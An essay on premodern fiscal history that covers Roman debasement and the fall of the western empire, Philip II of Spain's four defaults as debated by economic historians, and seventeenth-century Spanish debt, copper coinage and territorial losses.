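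Later that year he published an edict that set maximum prices for more than a thousand goods and services. In its preamble he complained that a soldier could lose his pay and his donative in a single purchase, and he threatened offenders with death. The limit for wheat was 100 denarii a modius, against about half a denarius in the first and second centuries, though the edict may have used a larger modius. Temin calculates that a 200-fold rise over 150 years averages just over 3.5 per cent a year, but most of the rise came late. If the price of wheat had doubled by 270 and jumped tenfold around 274, it then rose another tenfold in about 26 years, or 9 per cent a year. The Christian writer Lactantius, who hated Diocletian, reported that goods vanished from the markets and that the law eventually lapsed.

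Constantine found a more lasting answer in the solidus, a gold coin of about 4.5 grams that he began to strike around 310, at 72 to the pound. It kept its weight and purity for some seven centuries. He obtained much of the gold by confiscating temple treasures and taxing merchants, and his successors collected more and more of their taxes in it. Once the government both taxed and paid in gold, it no longer had to worry about the price of its base coin.

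People who had only base coin fared worse. In Egypt, an artaba of wheat cost under 2,000 drachmas at the start of the fourth century and more than 8 million by about 360, a rise of about 15 or 16 per cent a year. Prices rose far more in those sixty years than in the whole of the third century. A solidus was worth far too much to buy a loaf with, so the poor still needed small change, which kept losing value. Yet the empire kept its main territories despite several civil wars, and Constantine and his son Constantius II each ruled all of it for part of the time. This suggests that inflation by itself does not break up an empire.

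### The West breaks up with good gold

After 395 the empire had two emperors, one in Italy and one in Constantinople, and both struck solidi at Constantine's standard. A western law of 458 forbade tax collectors to refuse any solidus of full weight, except the "Gallic" solidus, whose gold was inferior. By 476 the western empire had ceased to exist in Italy.

The western Roman government had run short of taxpayers. In 406 the Vandals, Alans and Suebi crossed the Rhine, and they moved through Gaul into Spain while rival generals fought over the throne. Britain left Roman control around 410, the year the Goths sacked Rome. Fighting also reduced what the remaining provinces could pay. In 413 the government cut the taxes of several Italian regions to a fifth of the normal amount for five years because the Goths had devastated those regions.

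North Africa mattered most because it was rich, fed the city of Rome, and had needed few troops for its size, so most of its taxes could go to armies elsewhere. In 429, while the western generals were quarrelling again, the Vandals crossed from Spain, and in 439 they took Carthage. A treaty of 442 left them the richest land, around Carthage, which now paid the empire no taxes, and returned two of the poorer provinces, Numidia and part of Mauretania. These were in such bad condition that in 445 the emperor Valentinian III reduced their taxes to an eighth. Peter Heather estimates in *The Fall of the Roman Empire* (2005) that this reduction alone cost about 106,000 solidi a year, enough to keep some 18,000 infantry or 10,000 cavalry.

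When Valentinian introduced a new sales tax of one twenty-fourth in the mid-440s, he admitted in his laws that his revenue could not feed and clothe even the existing army, let alone new recruits. With fewer soldiers he was less able to recover lost land or hold what remained, and each further loss cut revenue again. Debasing the solidus would not have helped for long, since many of his soldiers were foreign allies who could weigh a coin or take land instead. In 476 the troops in Italy demanded a share of its farmland. When the government refused, the troops' leader, Odoacer, deposed the last western emperor in Italy.

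The shortage of revenue in the fifth century sped up the breakup, but it began when invasions and civil wars took away provinces. The empire had survived much more debased coinage while it still had those provinces' taxes. The eastern government used the same gold coin and faced enemies who were often as dangerous, but it kept Egypt, Syria and most of Asia Minor. In 468 it sent a huge fleet to win back Africa, at a cost of 130,000 pounds of gold by one ancient estimate. The Vandals burned much of the fleet, but fifty years later the treasury in Constantinople held 320,000 pounds of gold, according to the historian Procopius.

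## Why did Philip II of Spain default four times?

Philip II, who ruled Spain from 1556 to 1598, could borrow from some of the richest bankers in Europe, whereas Roman emperors had no bankers to turn to when silver ran short. He was at peace for only six months of his reign, and his debts reached about 60 per cent of a year's national output. He stopped paying his bankers in 1557, 1560, 1575 and 1596, but each time he could soon borrow again.

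Two pairs of economists who studied the loan contracts in the royal archive at Simancas explain the defaults differently. Drelichman and Voth (2010), in *The Sustainable Debts of Philip II*, argue that the king could afford his debts and was only temporarily short of cash. Álvarez-Nogal and Chamley, in *Debt policy under constraints between Philip II, the Cortes and Genoese bankers*, argue that the defaults came from his disputes with the cities of Castile over taxes. Both pairs reject historians' long-held view that the defaults proved war had bankrupted Spain.

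### Bonds, bank loans and silver

Castile, which had about four-fifths of Spain's people and paid for most of Philip's wars, borrowed in two ways.

A juro was a long-term bond that paid its owner a fixed income from a specific tax, such as the sales tax of Seville. Most juros had no end date, though the king could cancel one by repaying the principal. Local officials collected the tax and paid the bondholders before the king received anything, so he could not easily divert the money. Investors therefore accepted interest of only 5 to 7 per cent, and Philip never defaulted on his juros.

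An asiento was a short-term loan contract with one or more bankers, typically for about two years. The median cost was 14 per cent a year, but a banker could raise a large sum quickly and deliver it to an army in Flanders or Italy. About two-thirds of the money came through bankers from Genoa, who raised much of it from merchants and savers in Castile.

Philip regularly replaced expensive asientos with cheaper juros, but to do so he needed the Cortes, which represented 18 cities and classed each tax as "ordinary" or "extraordinary". With few exceptions, only ordinary taxes could back a juro. The most reliable of these was a fixed yearly sum that the cities paid in place of the sales tax. An extra million ducats a year, each worth about 35 grams of silver, could pay the interest on 14 million ducats of juros at 7.14 per cent, a common rate, or on 20 million at 5 per cent. Once interest had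 used up the ordinary revenue, the king could issue no more juros unless the cities agreed to pay more or interest rates fell.

American silver gave Philip an income that the Cortes did not control. The crown took a fifth of the silver sent to Spain, which came to 40 per cent of its revenue in some years and almost nothing in others. This income was too irregular to back juros (long-term bonds), so Philip mostly used it to repay asientos (short-term loans from bankers). If a fleet was late, he might have to find money for his bankers and his soldiers at the same time.

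### The four payment stops

Philip inherited 7.5 million ducats of asientos from his father, Charles V, at a time when interest on juros already took nearly all the ordinary revenue. In April 1557 he stopped payment on asientos and offered the bankers juros at 5 per cent. The Genoese accepted. Over the next few years they made new loans, and in return they could exchange these juros for ones paying 7.14 to 10 per cent. Accounts differ on whether this first stop affected the Fuggers, the German family that had financed Charles.

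The exchange covered only part of the debt. In November 1560 Philip stopped payment again, with 4.5 million ducats of asientos outstanding. The Cortes agreed to raise the cities' fixed sum by 37 per cent from 1562, which let him convert the remaining asientos into juros. The Fuggers eventually took over royal assets, including the mercury mines at Almadén. Such assets are hard to value, so there is no reliable figure for what lenders recovered from the first two defaults.

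The third default was the largest. From the late 1560s Philip was fighting a revolt in the Low Countries as well as the Ottoman Empire in the Mediterranean, and in 1574 his military spending exceeded his revenue by 25 per cent. On 1 September 1575 he stopped payment on 14.6 million ducats of asientos, about two years' revenue. The settlement of December 1577 replaced them mostly with juros. Drelichman and Voth calculate that lenders recovered 62 per cent on average. Those who held juros as collateral got back almost 80 per cent, and those without collateral about half. The bankers also agreed to lend another 5 million.

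In November 1596, with England and France threatening Spain itself, Philip stopped payment on 7 million ducats, about 65 per cent of a year's revenue. The cities had granted a special tax after the defeat of his Armada against England, but it had just expired, and the Cortes could not agree to renew it. Lenders settled within about a year and recovered 80 per cent.

### Reconstructing the accounts

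Philip had only a rough idea of his finances. Drelichman and Voth reconstructed them for 1566 to 1596 by going through every clause of 416 asientos. Earlier historians had added up the sums on the first pages, but some of that money was only being transferred from one place to another. Actual loans made up about 80 per cent of the total.

Other figures needed more guesswork. Few contracts separated interest from principal, so Drelichman and Voth calculated each loan's rate of return from all the promised payments and spread the cost evenly over its life. They found the interest bill on juros for only six years between 1560 and 1598, and assumed it changed steadily between them. For years without tax records, they used the lower of the two nearest figures. They took military spending from studies of individual campaigns.

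No continuous record survives of what the court and civil government spent. Drelichman and Voth inferred this spending from the rise in total debt between estimates for 1565, 1575 and 1596, assuming that it was constant after adjusting for inflation. They arrived at 18.7 million ducats over 31 years, compared with more than 140 million for the military.

The table gives yearly averages in millions of ducats.

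| | 1566–74 | 1575–84 | 1585–96 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Revenue | 5.17 | 7.88 | 9.60 |
| Military spending | 3.40 | 3.04 | 6.95 |
| Court and civil spending | 0.54 | 0.59 | 0.66 |
| Primary surplus | 1.24 | 4.25 | 1.99 |
| Debt service | 3.12 | 3.47 | 4.70 |
| Overall balance | −1.89 | +0.78 | −2.71 |
| Total debt | 30.35 | 37.37 | 54.07 |

In every period, revenue more than covered all spending except debt service. Between the first period and the last, revenue rose by 86 per cent and debt by 78 per cent. With debt service included, the budget was in surplus only in the middle period, when the cities paid more tax and there was less fighting in the Low Countries.

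### Could Castile afford its debts?

To keep his debt from outgrowing his revenue, Philip needed a large enough primary surplus. To work out how much debt a given surplus could support, Drelichman and Voth use a formula from the International Monetary Fund, with debt and the primary surplus both measured relative to revenue:

supportable debt = primary surplus ÷ (interest rate − growth rate of revenue)

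For 1565 to 1596 as a whole, this gives 0.315 ÷ (0.094 − 0.0337), or about 5.2 times annual revenue. Actual debt averaged 5.5 times revenue, so they conclude that Philip's debts were sustainable.

The first four rows below are their results. The last three use the same formula with less favourable assumptions about the future.

| | Primary surplus, % of revenue | Interest, % | Growth, % | Supportable debt, times revenue | Actual debt |
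|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1565–96 | 31.5 | 9.4 | 3.37 | 5.2 | 5.5 |
| 1565–74 | 24.9 | 10.2 | 3.38 | 3.6 | 5.9 |
| 1574–84 | 45.4 | 9.3 | 3.28 | 7.5 | 4.8 |
| 1584–96 | 20.1 | 8.8 | 3.44 | 3.7 | 5.7 |
| 1565–96, interest one point higher | 31.5 | 10.4 | 3.37 | 4.5 | 5.5 |
| 1565–96, slower growth | 31.5 | 9.4 | 2.0 | 4.3 | 5.5 |
| 1584–96, slower growth | 20.1 | 8.8 | 2.0 | 3.0 | 5.7 |

The close match for the whole period is less informative than it looks. Drelichman and Voth calculated civil spending from the rise in debt, so the total primary surplus in their accounts has to equal debt service minus that rise, whatever the court really spent. Because debt and revenue grew at about the same rate, the formula almost automatically gives a figure close to the actual debt. The useful finding is that Philip owed about the same multiple of his revenue at the end of the period as at the start.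 This depends on the revenue figures and a few estimates of total debt.

In the first and last periods, debt was more than 50 per cent above the supportable level. The figures look healthy only for 1574 to 1584, when a default had suspended payments on asientos for two years and the cities had agreed to pay more. Lenders also wrote off about 7 million ducats in the last two defaults, based on Drelichman and Voth's recovery rates. Without those write-offs, Philip would have owed about 73 million ducats at his death instead of 66 million, not counting any extra interest. His debt would have been 6.5 times his final year's revenue instead of 5.8.

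The growth rate of 3.37 per cent a year, which doubles revenue every 21 years, is also a doubtful guide to the future. Castile's revenue grew this fast for a generation through inflation, more silver and two large tax increases, but Álvarez-Nogal and Chamley think its economy had stopped growing in the 1580s. If growth had slowed to 2 per cent after 1596 and nothing else had changed, Castile could have supported a debt of only three times its revenue.

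Drelichman and Voth report that their conclusion holds when they use other growth rates, other estimates of what asientos cost, or national output in place of revenue. It also holds when they leave out the debt reductions from the defaults. But estimates of Castile's output differ by more than 200 per cent, so the check using output is weak.

Comparisons with other states are stronger evidence that Castile's debt was sustainable. Debt service took 51 per cent of Castile's revenue on average, against 43 per cent in eighteenth-century Britain and 68 per cent in the seventeenth-century Dutch Republic. In 1801 Britain owed 13.7 times its revenue. Low interest rates make such large debts much easier to sustain. With interest at 5 per cent and the same surplus and growth, the formula would have allowed Castile a debt of 19 times its revenue.

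Castile was therefore not hopelessly insolvent, but it probably could not have repaid everything on the original terms without either peace or higher taxes.

### Ruined bankers or patient ones?

The French historian Fernand Braudel thought that only foolish bankers would have kept lending to Philip, and that each default ruined one group of lenders and another took its place, first Germans, then Genoese, then Portuguese and Spaniards. Drelichman and Voth tested this in *Lending to the Borrower from Hell*, using 438 contracts from 1566 to 1600. The Genoese provided 67 per cent of the loans before the 1575 default and 64 per cent after it, while the German share more than doubled. On average, 85 per cent of the money came from bankers who had recently lent to Philip. These figures do not easily fit Braudel's account.

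The historian I. A. A. Thompson gave a more plausible version of the insolvency view when he wrote of "an unbridgeable gap between unavoidable expenditure and disposable income". Castile certainly had a gap during its heaviest fighting, but the surplus after 1575 shows that peace and new taxes could close it. Thompson also saw the regular defaults as part of how the monarchy financed itself.

Spending jumped before 1575 and again in 1596, which fits the view that Philip II defaulted simply because he was short of cash. Changes in silver income explain the timing less well. Drelichman and Voth point to low silver receipts before three of the four defaults, but according to Álvarez-Nogal and Chamley, receipts in 1575 were about 50 percent above the average of the previous three years. Receipts were 6.2 million ducats in 1595 and 3.5 million in 1596, after averaging only 1.2 million from 1591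 to 1594. The king did not default when silver was scarcest, although one or two good years might not have made up for several bad ones.

The bankers were also still lending. In the first eight months of 1575, they signed new asientos for 4.8 million ducats, a record for so short a time.

### Did the bankers expect to lose money?

Another explanation is that the king and his bankers both knew he would pay less when times were bad. Drelichman and Voth (2013), in *Risk Sharing with the Monarch*, found that 270 of 393 asientos included clauses for when something went wrong, or options for the king or banker to change the payments.

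In 1591, for example, the Genoese banker Tomás Fiesco agreed to provide 300,000 écus, most of it for the army in Flanders. The king promised to repay 90,100 ducats when that year's silver fleet arrived. If all went to plan, Fiesco would earn 23.2 per cent a year. If the fleet was late, the king could pay later with a penalty of 1 per cent a month, which would raise Fiesco's return only to 24.0 per cent. If the fleet arrived but the king still chose to wait, Fiesco could cancel his remaining deliveries and earn 39.8 per cent, so choosing to delay would cost the king far more than a late fleet.

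Drelichman and Voth see the defaults as extending these clauses to disasters too large or unusual for a contract to cover, such as a major war. If so, the bankers had already allowed for the risk and had no reason to charge more afterwards. New asientos were indeed no more expensive after 1575 than before, and no smaller on average.

But the bankers did change their terms. Before 1575, many contracts let a banker sell the juros he held as collateral only after the king had missed a payment. These clauses disappeared after the default, and bankers instead asked for the right to exchange their loans for juros whenever they wished. Philip also borrowed little until the mid-1580s, and by then his finances had recovered, making him a safer borrower. The wars are also hard to describe purely as bad luck, since Philip chose to continue some of them and planned the Armada years in advance. The bankers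 probably expected some losses, but they seem to have learned from the size or manner of this default.

### The struggle with the cities

Álvarez-Nogal and Chamley attribute the 1575 default to the limit on juros. In 1573 Philip asked the Cortes for higher taxes to pay off all his debts within thirty years. The cities argued over the terms and resisted a new tax on flour. In September 1574 Philip raised the fixed sum they paid in tax from 1.2 million ducats to 3.7 million without their consent. The cities would not cooperate, and by 1577 royal agents were collecting only about 2 million. Bankers could not rely on such a tax to back juros.

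*Philip II against the Cortes and the credit freeze of 1575-1577* (Álvarez-Nogal and Chamley, 2015) reports that after the payment stop, the Genoese no longer repaid their Castilian lenders, who then could not pay their own creditors. The great fairs at Medina del Campo, where merchants settled their accounts, did not meet again until 1578. Two banks failed in Seville. In Segovia, the authorities jailed forty prominent men who had invested in a bank that could not pay its debts.

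Philip meanwhile protected the Genoese from their creditors. The accountant Sebastián López de Orozco had lent 1,792 ducats to Nicolao de Grimaldo, one of the king's main bankers. López de Orozco could not get the money back and faced prison over his own debts, while Grimaldo was free to pursue his debtors.

Philip and the bankers had agreed on terms by March 1577, but he did not sign. A letter in his name that summer, about the bankers' settlement and the cities' tax, read, "I hold each matter much dependent on the other". In October the cities voted to pay about twice the old amount. In December, once the Cortes had finished its business, Philip signed the settlement on the March terms.

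This is strong evidence that the tax dispute made the default last so long. The evidence that Philip stopped payment to pressure the cities is weaker, because it comes mostly from what he did afterwards. The historian A. W. Lovett believed that the bankers had refused to lend any more and that the king, in desperation, took back the taxes he had promised them. The new loans of 1575 are evidence against such a refusal, but a king who feared that credit would soon run out might have acted the same way.

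The limit on juros also helps explain why Philip did not default in 1588. His military spending exceeded his revenue that year, as it had in 1574. But in 1588 interest on juros was well below the ordinary revenue, so he could still convert short-term debt into juros. The cities also quickly granted a new tax after the Armada's defeat. By 1596 interest had caught up with the ordinary revenue again.

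Álvarez-Nogal and Chamley also object to judging the debt against total revenue, since silver and extraordinary taxes could not normally back juros. Their objection applies to whether the king could convert his debts in a given year. Total revenue still matters over a longer period, because silver that paid for soldiers or repaid asientos reduced the need to issue juros. The short-term debts built up because of war, and the king could not convert them into cheaper debt because his power to tax was limited.

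### How much did lenders lose in 1575?

Drelichman and Voth put lenders' average loss from the 1575 default at 38 per cent, while Álvarez-Nogal and Chamley think it was at most 11 per cent.

The settlement covered 15.2 million ducats. The king paid 8 million of this in juros whose interest he had cut from 7.14 to 5 per cent, and 2.4 million in other juros at their market price. He paid the remaining 4.8 million partly in juros at 3.33 per cent and partly in rights over former church lands.

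Most of the disagreement over how much lenders recovered comes from the choice of interest rate. A bond that pays 5 ducats a year is worth 100 ducats if similar bonds yield 5 per cent, but only 70 if they yield 7.14. If the market rate was 5 per cent, and the church rights were worth as much as the 3.33 per cent juros, lenders recovered 89 per cent. At 7.14 per cent they recovered 67 per cent, close to Drelichman and Voth's estimate of 62. Some sales in the early 1570s suggest a rate of 5.88 per cent, which gives a recovery of 78 per cent.

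Drelichman and Voth reply that lenders without collateral lost about half of what the king owed them, which does not look like a voluntary bond exchange. The king could have legally cut the interest on his juros by offering to repay them in full, but he had suspended payments and lacked the cash to repay the bankers.

### The sack of Antwerp

The default of 1575 came during the war in the Low Countries, where Spanish soldiers often waited months or years for their pay. They mutinied 32 times during Philip's reign. The Spanish governor, Luis de Requesens, died in March 1576, and that summer unpaid troops who had just captured Zierikzee mutinied and seized another town, Aalst. On 4 November mutineers and other Spanish soldiers sacked Antwerp, a loyal city and one of the richest in Europe, and killed thousands of people.

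Four days later, provinces that had stayed loyal to Philip agreed with the rebels to drive out the Spanish troops. Spain lost control of most of the Low Countries. It recaptured Antwerp in 1585 but never regained the whole of Holland and Zeeland, which became the core of the Dutch Republic.

The economist James Conklin argued that the Genoese caused the mutiny by refusing to transfer money to Flanders after the default, and that this forced the king to settle with them. Drelichman and Voth found that German and Spanish bankers kept making transfers. Bankers sent 1.61 million ducats in 1575 and 0.89 million in 1576, when the crown also shipped nearly 0.4 million in coin. By Drelichman and Voth's account, the king owed the mutineers 123,000 écus in August 1576 and had sent 300,000 for them since May. They instead blame the lack of a loyal governor to carry out the king's orders after Requesens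 died. Opponents of Spanish influence had taken over the council that governed in his place.

Their figures show that funding did not stop completely, but total transfers still fell by about a fifth from 1575. The army also received money that this comparison leaves out. Álvarez-Nogal and Chamley cite figures that put Castile's spending in Flanders at 3.6 million escudos in 1574 and 2.5 million in 1575 (an escudo was worth roughly as much as a ducat), far more than the bankers' transfers. But the money Philip sent from Spain helped only if it reached the soldiers.

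Late pay was the soldiers' main grievance, and the collapse of Spanish authority made this mutiny far worse than most. The default probably added to the shortage of money, but the army had mutinied over pay before it and did so again afterwards. The sack did not force Philip to settle quickly either, since he waited another thirteen months to sign an agreement.

### What the Dutch war and the Armada cost

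Between 1566 and 1596 Philip spent 77.3 million ducats on the Army of Flanders, 53 per cent of his military spending. The Armada of 1588 cost about 10 million, and he spent a similar sum on rebuilding the fleet after its defeat. Drelichman and Voth equate the Armada's cost with two years' revenue, but by their own averages for the period it was about one year's. The Dutch war was a much larger burden than the Armada, which was itself partly an attempt to win that war by ending English help for the rebels.

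The Army of Flanders cost 16.8 million ducats from 1577 to 1586 and 40.6 million over the next ten years. Drelichman and Voth estimate that if Spain had won in 1588 and could have cut spending back to its earlier level, Philip would have died owing 39 million ducats instead of 66 million. Most of the gain would have come from lower military spending. They guess that he could have collected about half a million ducats a year in taxes from Holland, while peace would have saved him about 2.5 million.

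Letting Holland and Zeeland go might have been cheaper than fighting to keep them. But Philip and his advisers thought that losing them would encourage revolts and attacks elsewhere in the empire, so they kept paying for the war.

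## Did debt and copper coin bring down Spanish power after 1598?

Philip II's successors fought the Dutch until 1648, apart from a truce between 1609 and 1621, and from 1635 they also fought France. The crown stopped payment on its bank loans in 1607, 1627, 1647, 1652, 1662 and 1666. Over the same period Portugal broke away, Spain recognised Dutch independence, and France took land on Spain's borders. Ferguson argues that interest took a growing share of revenue until the crown could no longer pay for its commitments and had to retreat. Interest did become crushing, but mostly after Spain had lost these territories.

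### How defaults raised the interest bill

As under Philip II, the king usually settled a default by turning asientos (short-term bank loans) into juros (long-term bonds). If he owed his bankers 10 million ducats over the next three years, giving them juros at 5 per cent instead would cut his payments to 500,000 ducats a year, but he had to keep paying until he returned the principal, which he rarely did. He also could not use the tax that paid this interest to secure his next loan. In the settlement of July 1648, for example, the bankers received juros funded by the salt tax and a 1 per cent sales tax.

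According to Andrés Ucendo and Lanza García (2024), in *Estructura y tendencias del gasto de la Hacienda Real de Castilla*, the crown also gave juros to merchants from whom it had taken forced loans. From 1634 it regularly withheld part of the interest on existing juros, often half. At first it compensated the owners with new juros, which increased the interest due in later years, but eventually it stopped compensating them.

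Drelichman explains that this also damaged the market for short-term loans, because bankers had relied on juros as safe collateral. The Genoese withdrew after the default of 1627. Portuguese and Spanish bankers replaced them, but lent far less after 1647.

The table compares the interest due with the crown's total revenue in Castile, in millions of ducats. The revenue figures come from *Estructura y evolución de los ingresos de la Real Hacienda de Castilla* (Andrés Ucendo and Lanza García, 2008). Some of the interest figures are from a year or two earlier or later.

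| Year | Revenue | Interest due on juros | Interest as share of revenue |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1599 | 9.7 | 4.6 | 48% |
| 1623 | 13.6 | 5.6 | 41% |
| 1640 | 18.1 | 6.6 | 36% |
| 1655 | 16.1 | 7.8 | 48% |
| 1666 | 18.4 | 10.7 | 58% |
| 1688 | 11.9 | 11.2 | 94% |

The jump after 1655 is partly due to a difference in what was counted, because the 1655 figure leaves out juros that the pledged taxes could not cover. A fuller count for 1659 gives 10 million.

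Ferguson reports that outstanding juros grew 3.4-fold between 1594 and 1687. The interest due grew only about 2.4-fold, which would fit a fall in the average rate from about 7 to 5 per cent. He also reports that interest rose from 52 per cent of Castilian revenue in 1667 to 87 per cent in 1687, citing a forthcoming study by Andrés Ucendo and Lanza García. Their earlier totals give 58 and 94 per cent, so his figures are probably based on a similarly broad measure of revenue, including American silver and the interest the crown kept back. The main taxes alone brought in 8.4 million escudos in 1687 (an escudo was by then worth slightly less than a ducat), while the interest due was 12.3 million, or 146 per cent of those taxes. The crown did not pay all of this interest, and historians do not know how much it paid.

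Interest took a larger share of revenue in 1687 than in 1667, mostly because revenue fell by 35 per cent, while interest due grew by about 5 per cent. Revenue fell largely because the crown cut taxes in the 1680s. In 1640, when Portugal and Catalonia revolted, interest took a smaller share of revenue than in 1599.

### How the crown profited from copper

Castile's small change, vellón, had traditionally contained a little silver. In the late 1590s the crown began to mint it from copper alone, and from 1617 it did so on a much larger scale. The seigniorage was high because copper cost little.

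The crown could also restamp coins that people already had. In 1603 it ordered them to bring in older vellón and stamped it with twice its former value. Someone who handed over 100 coins got back 50, worth the same in total, and the crown kept the rest. Restamping a million ducats of old coin this way therefore gave the crown another million, minus expenses. The owners seemed to lose nothing, but prices later rose because there was more money to spend.

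The crown's profits from vellón were irregular. From 1621 to 1626 they came to about 2 million ducats a year, roughly 15 per cent of revenue, but over the whole period from 1621 to 1640 they supplied only about 5 per cent. A decree of November 1651 that raised the value of vellón brought in 8.8 million, more than half a normal year's revenue, and new coins containing a little silver earned about 4.5 million between 1661 and 1664. The advantage of vellón was that the king could get the money quickly. Andrés Ucendo and Lanza García note that in the 1620s Philip IV preferred vellón and supposedly voluntary gifts because neither needed the express consent of the Cortes.

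### Why silver coin stayed sound

The same kings left the silver real almost unchanged until 1686, when they issued a lighter version for domestic use. Motomura, in *The Best and Worst of Currencies*, explains this as price discrimination, in which a seller charges more where customers have no alternative. Gold and silver coins competed internationally with those of other states. A Genoese banker or a supplier in Antwerp would have given less for a lighter real, so the crown had little to gain by debasing it. But ordinary Castilians needed small change for wages and bread, and only the crown could legally supply it.

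People spent their copper and saved their silver or sent it abroad. By the mid-1620s silver had largely disappeared from everyday use in Castile, according to *The 1628 Castilian Crydown*. Anyone who needed silver coin then had to pay a premium in copper above its face value. At a premium of 50 per cent, 100 maravedís in silver cost 150 in copper.

In the next table, the premiums up to 1666 follow from how Andrés Ucendo and Lanza García convert copper revenue into silver. The last two premiums come from the treasury's spending plans.

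| Year | Premium on silver | Value of revenue in silver, million ducats |
|---|---|---|
| 1599 | 0% | 9.7 |
| 1623 | 10% | 12.8 |
| 1640 | 47% | 13.2 |
| 1655 | 50% | 11.1 |
| 1666 | 130% | 8.8 |
| 1678 | 213% | – |
| 1680 | 244% | – |

The premium on silver hurt the crown badly because it collected most taxes in copper but had to pay its armies in Flanders and Italy in silver. Its revenue nearly doubled at face value between 1599 and 1666 but fell slightly when measured in silver. For 1680 the crown planned to spend 2.8 million escudos in silver and 6.5 million in copper. Buying the silver would have taken 9.8 million in copper, so silver made up less than a third of the planned spending but 60 per cent of the cost, even before interest and transport.

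To bring the premium down, the crown periodically cut the face value of vellón overnight. In August 1628 it halved the coin's value, but prices and the premium fell much less, and everyone who held copper lost money. The crown made further cuts in 1642, 1652, 1664 and 1680. The 1652 cut came only seven months after the decree that had raised the coin's value, and the king defaulted on his bankers five weeks later.

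The most severe cut, in February 1680, reduced the coin to a quarter of its face value, and in May the crown withdrew the old coin. Prices and the premium dropped sharply, but too little money was left for ordinary trade. Taxpayers fell behind, many of the contractors who collected taxes went bankrupt, and in 1683 and 1684 the crown reduced the main taxes by more than a third.

These cuts made the juros harder to pay, because their interest was a fixed sum. If bondholders had received all the interest due in 1667 in copper, it would have been worth about 4.6 million ducats in silver, the same as in 1598. Inflation had been reducing the debt's real value at the bondholders' expense, but after 1680 the crown collected fewer coins in tax and still owed the same number in interest. It responded in 1688 by roughly halving the interest and limiting ordinary government spending to 4 million escudos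 a year.

### War taxes, plague and American silver

Castile's economy was shrinking during this period, which left less to tax. Income per head had grown in the sixteenth century but fell in the seventeenth, and historians have blamed taxes, American silver and the loss of population.

Plague killed perhaps half a million people in Castile between 1596 and 1602. The tax figures of Andrés Ucendo and Lanza García imply a population of about 4.6 million around 1640, compared with over 5 million in the 1590s. The steepest losses came early in the century, before the largest tax increases, so the increases cannot have caused most of the losses. But the falling population made taxes heavier for those who remained, because the crown did not automatically lower a province's quota when people died or moved away.

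Taxes per head rose from at most 550 maravedís in the 1590s to 782 in 1613 and 1,146 in 1666. Much of this was inflation, but the crown's taxes also rose as a share of national output, from an estimated 8 per cent in the 1580s to 12 per cent in 1660. An extra 4 per cent of output seems too little to ruin an economy by itself. Andrés Ucendo and Lanza García (2010), in *Presentación. Hacienda y economía en la Castilla del siglo XVII*, think that Castilians probably paid no more than people in other countries, and that other features of the system, such as new taxes, did harm. The main increases fell on sales, especially of wine and meat, so they discouraged trade as well as taking people's money.

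American silver could have damaged Spanish industry by raising prices and wages, which would have made Spanish cloth expensive abroad and foreign cloth cheap in Spain. In *The Curse of Moctezuma* (2005), Drelichman found that goods Spaniards could not import did become more expensive relative to goods they could, as this explanation predicts.

Drelichman thinks that without American silver, which the Cortes did not control, the king would have had to bargain harder with the assembly, as English kings did with Parliament. This argument fits the reign of Philip II better than those of his successors. The crown's receipts of silver fell from 3.2 million ducats in 1594 to 0.5 million in 1655, only 3 per cent of its revenue. By then most of its income came from taxes, many of which the Cortes had voted. Henriques and Palma compared how often parliaments met, how heavily rulers debased the coinage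 and what interest they paid in England, Castile and Portugal. They found no sign that Iberian institutions were worse than England's before the English Civil War of the 1640s. If they are right, poor institutions may have been partly a result of Spain's decline.

*American Treasure and the Decline of Spain* (Charotti, Palma and Pereira dos Santos, 2022) gives the most direct estimate of the silver's effect. It compares Spain with an average of other European economies, weighted to match Spain before the silver arrived. By the mid-seventeenth century, Spanish prices were up to 200 per cent higher than this average. Spain's income per head was higher for about a century, but by 1750 it was about 40 per cent lower.

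The early boom is good evidence that the silver mattered. The later gap is harder to interpret, because the method can't separate the effect of silver from anything else that affected Spain more than the comparison countries, including plagues and the Habsburgs' wars. Estimates of national income this far back are also rough. Silver may have caused part of the decline by paying for wars that Castile then had to fund through taxes.

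### What money explains about the lost territories

Ferguson considers a great power at risk when its debt service exceeds its military spending for a long time. Castile stayed within this limit in the two decades before Portugal seceded, spending 199 million ducats on war and 126 million on debt between 1621 and 1640. In 1614, during the truce with the Dutch, interest on juros was nearly twice the military budget, yet no province seceded. By 1703 debt took 42 per cent of spending and war 24 per cent. Ferguson's measure therefore fits Spain's weakness at the end of the seventeenth century much better than its losses in the 1640s.

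The crown could be desperately short of money without crossing that limit. For 1647 it planned to spend 13.9 million escudos, including 4 million in financing costs, but had assigned only about 4.2 million ducats of revenue to cover this spending. It suspended payments to its bankers that autumn and recognised Dutch independence a few months later.

The shortage of money helps explain when Spain made peace with the Dutch, but peace talks had begun before the default, and Spain also wanted to free troops for Catalonia and Portugal. In 1648 it gave up a claim to provinces it had not governed since the 1570s.

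Portugal is a better example of how fiscal pressure can break up an empire. It had shared a king with Spain since 1580 but kept its own laws, taxes and colonies. The Count-Duke of Olivares, Philip IV's chief minister, wanted the kingdoms outside Castile to contribute more to the monarchy's wars. In the mid-1620s he proposed a common reserve of 140,000 men, to which Portugal and Catalonia would each supply 16,000. The Catalan assembly refused to pay. New taxes set off riots in the Portuguese city of Évora in 1637.

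Olivares then stationed an army in Catalonia to fight France, and the province revolted in the summer of 1640. When the king ordered Portuguese nobles to help put down the revolt, a group of them seized Lisbon in December and proclaimed the Duke of Braganza king.

The need for war money therefore helped to cause the revolt, because it led to demands on provinces that had paid relatively little. Copper coin mattered much less. Vellón was Castilian money, and Castile, which suffered most from both the coinage and the taxes, did not rebel on a similar scale. Portugal also had a native claimant to the throne and a government that could run the country without Madrid.

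Spain also could not afford full campaigns to recover both Catalonia and Portugal, and it put Catalonia first. From 1641 to 1647 it spent just over a million ducats a year on the army in Catalonia, but only about 550,000 on the forces in Extremadura and Galicia, which faced Portugal. At the same time it was sending 2.2 million a year to Flanders. It recovered Barcelona in 1652, but in 1659 it ceded Catalan lands north of the Pyrenees to France.

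Spain then turned to Portugal, but by then Spanish credit was poor and the premium on silver was rising. The president of the treasury said the crown needed 20 million escudos for 1663, but Andrés Ucendo and Lanza García found that it supplied 9.5 million. The Portuguese, with English help, won the decisive battles, and Spain recognised their independence in 1668. A richer Spain might have reconquered Portugal in the 1640s, before the new king had built up an army and found allies.

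Spain's largest loss of European territory came later. In 1697 officials listed 11.4 million escudos of annual obligations, mostly military, and at least half had no assigned revenue. Yet in that year's peace with France, Spain got back nearly everything the French had taken in the war. It lost the southern Low Countries, Milan, Naples and Sicily only after Charles II died childless in 1700 and the other powers fought over who should succeed him, in a war whose outcome Spain was too poor to decide.

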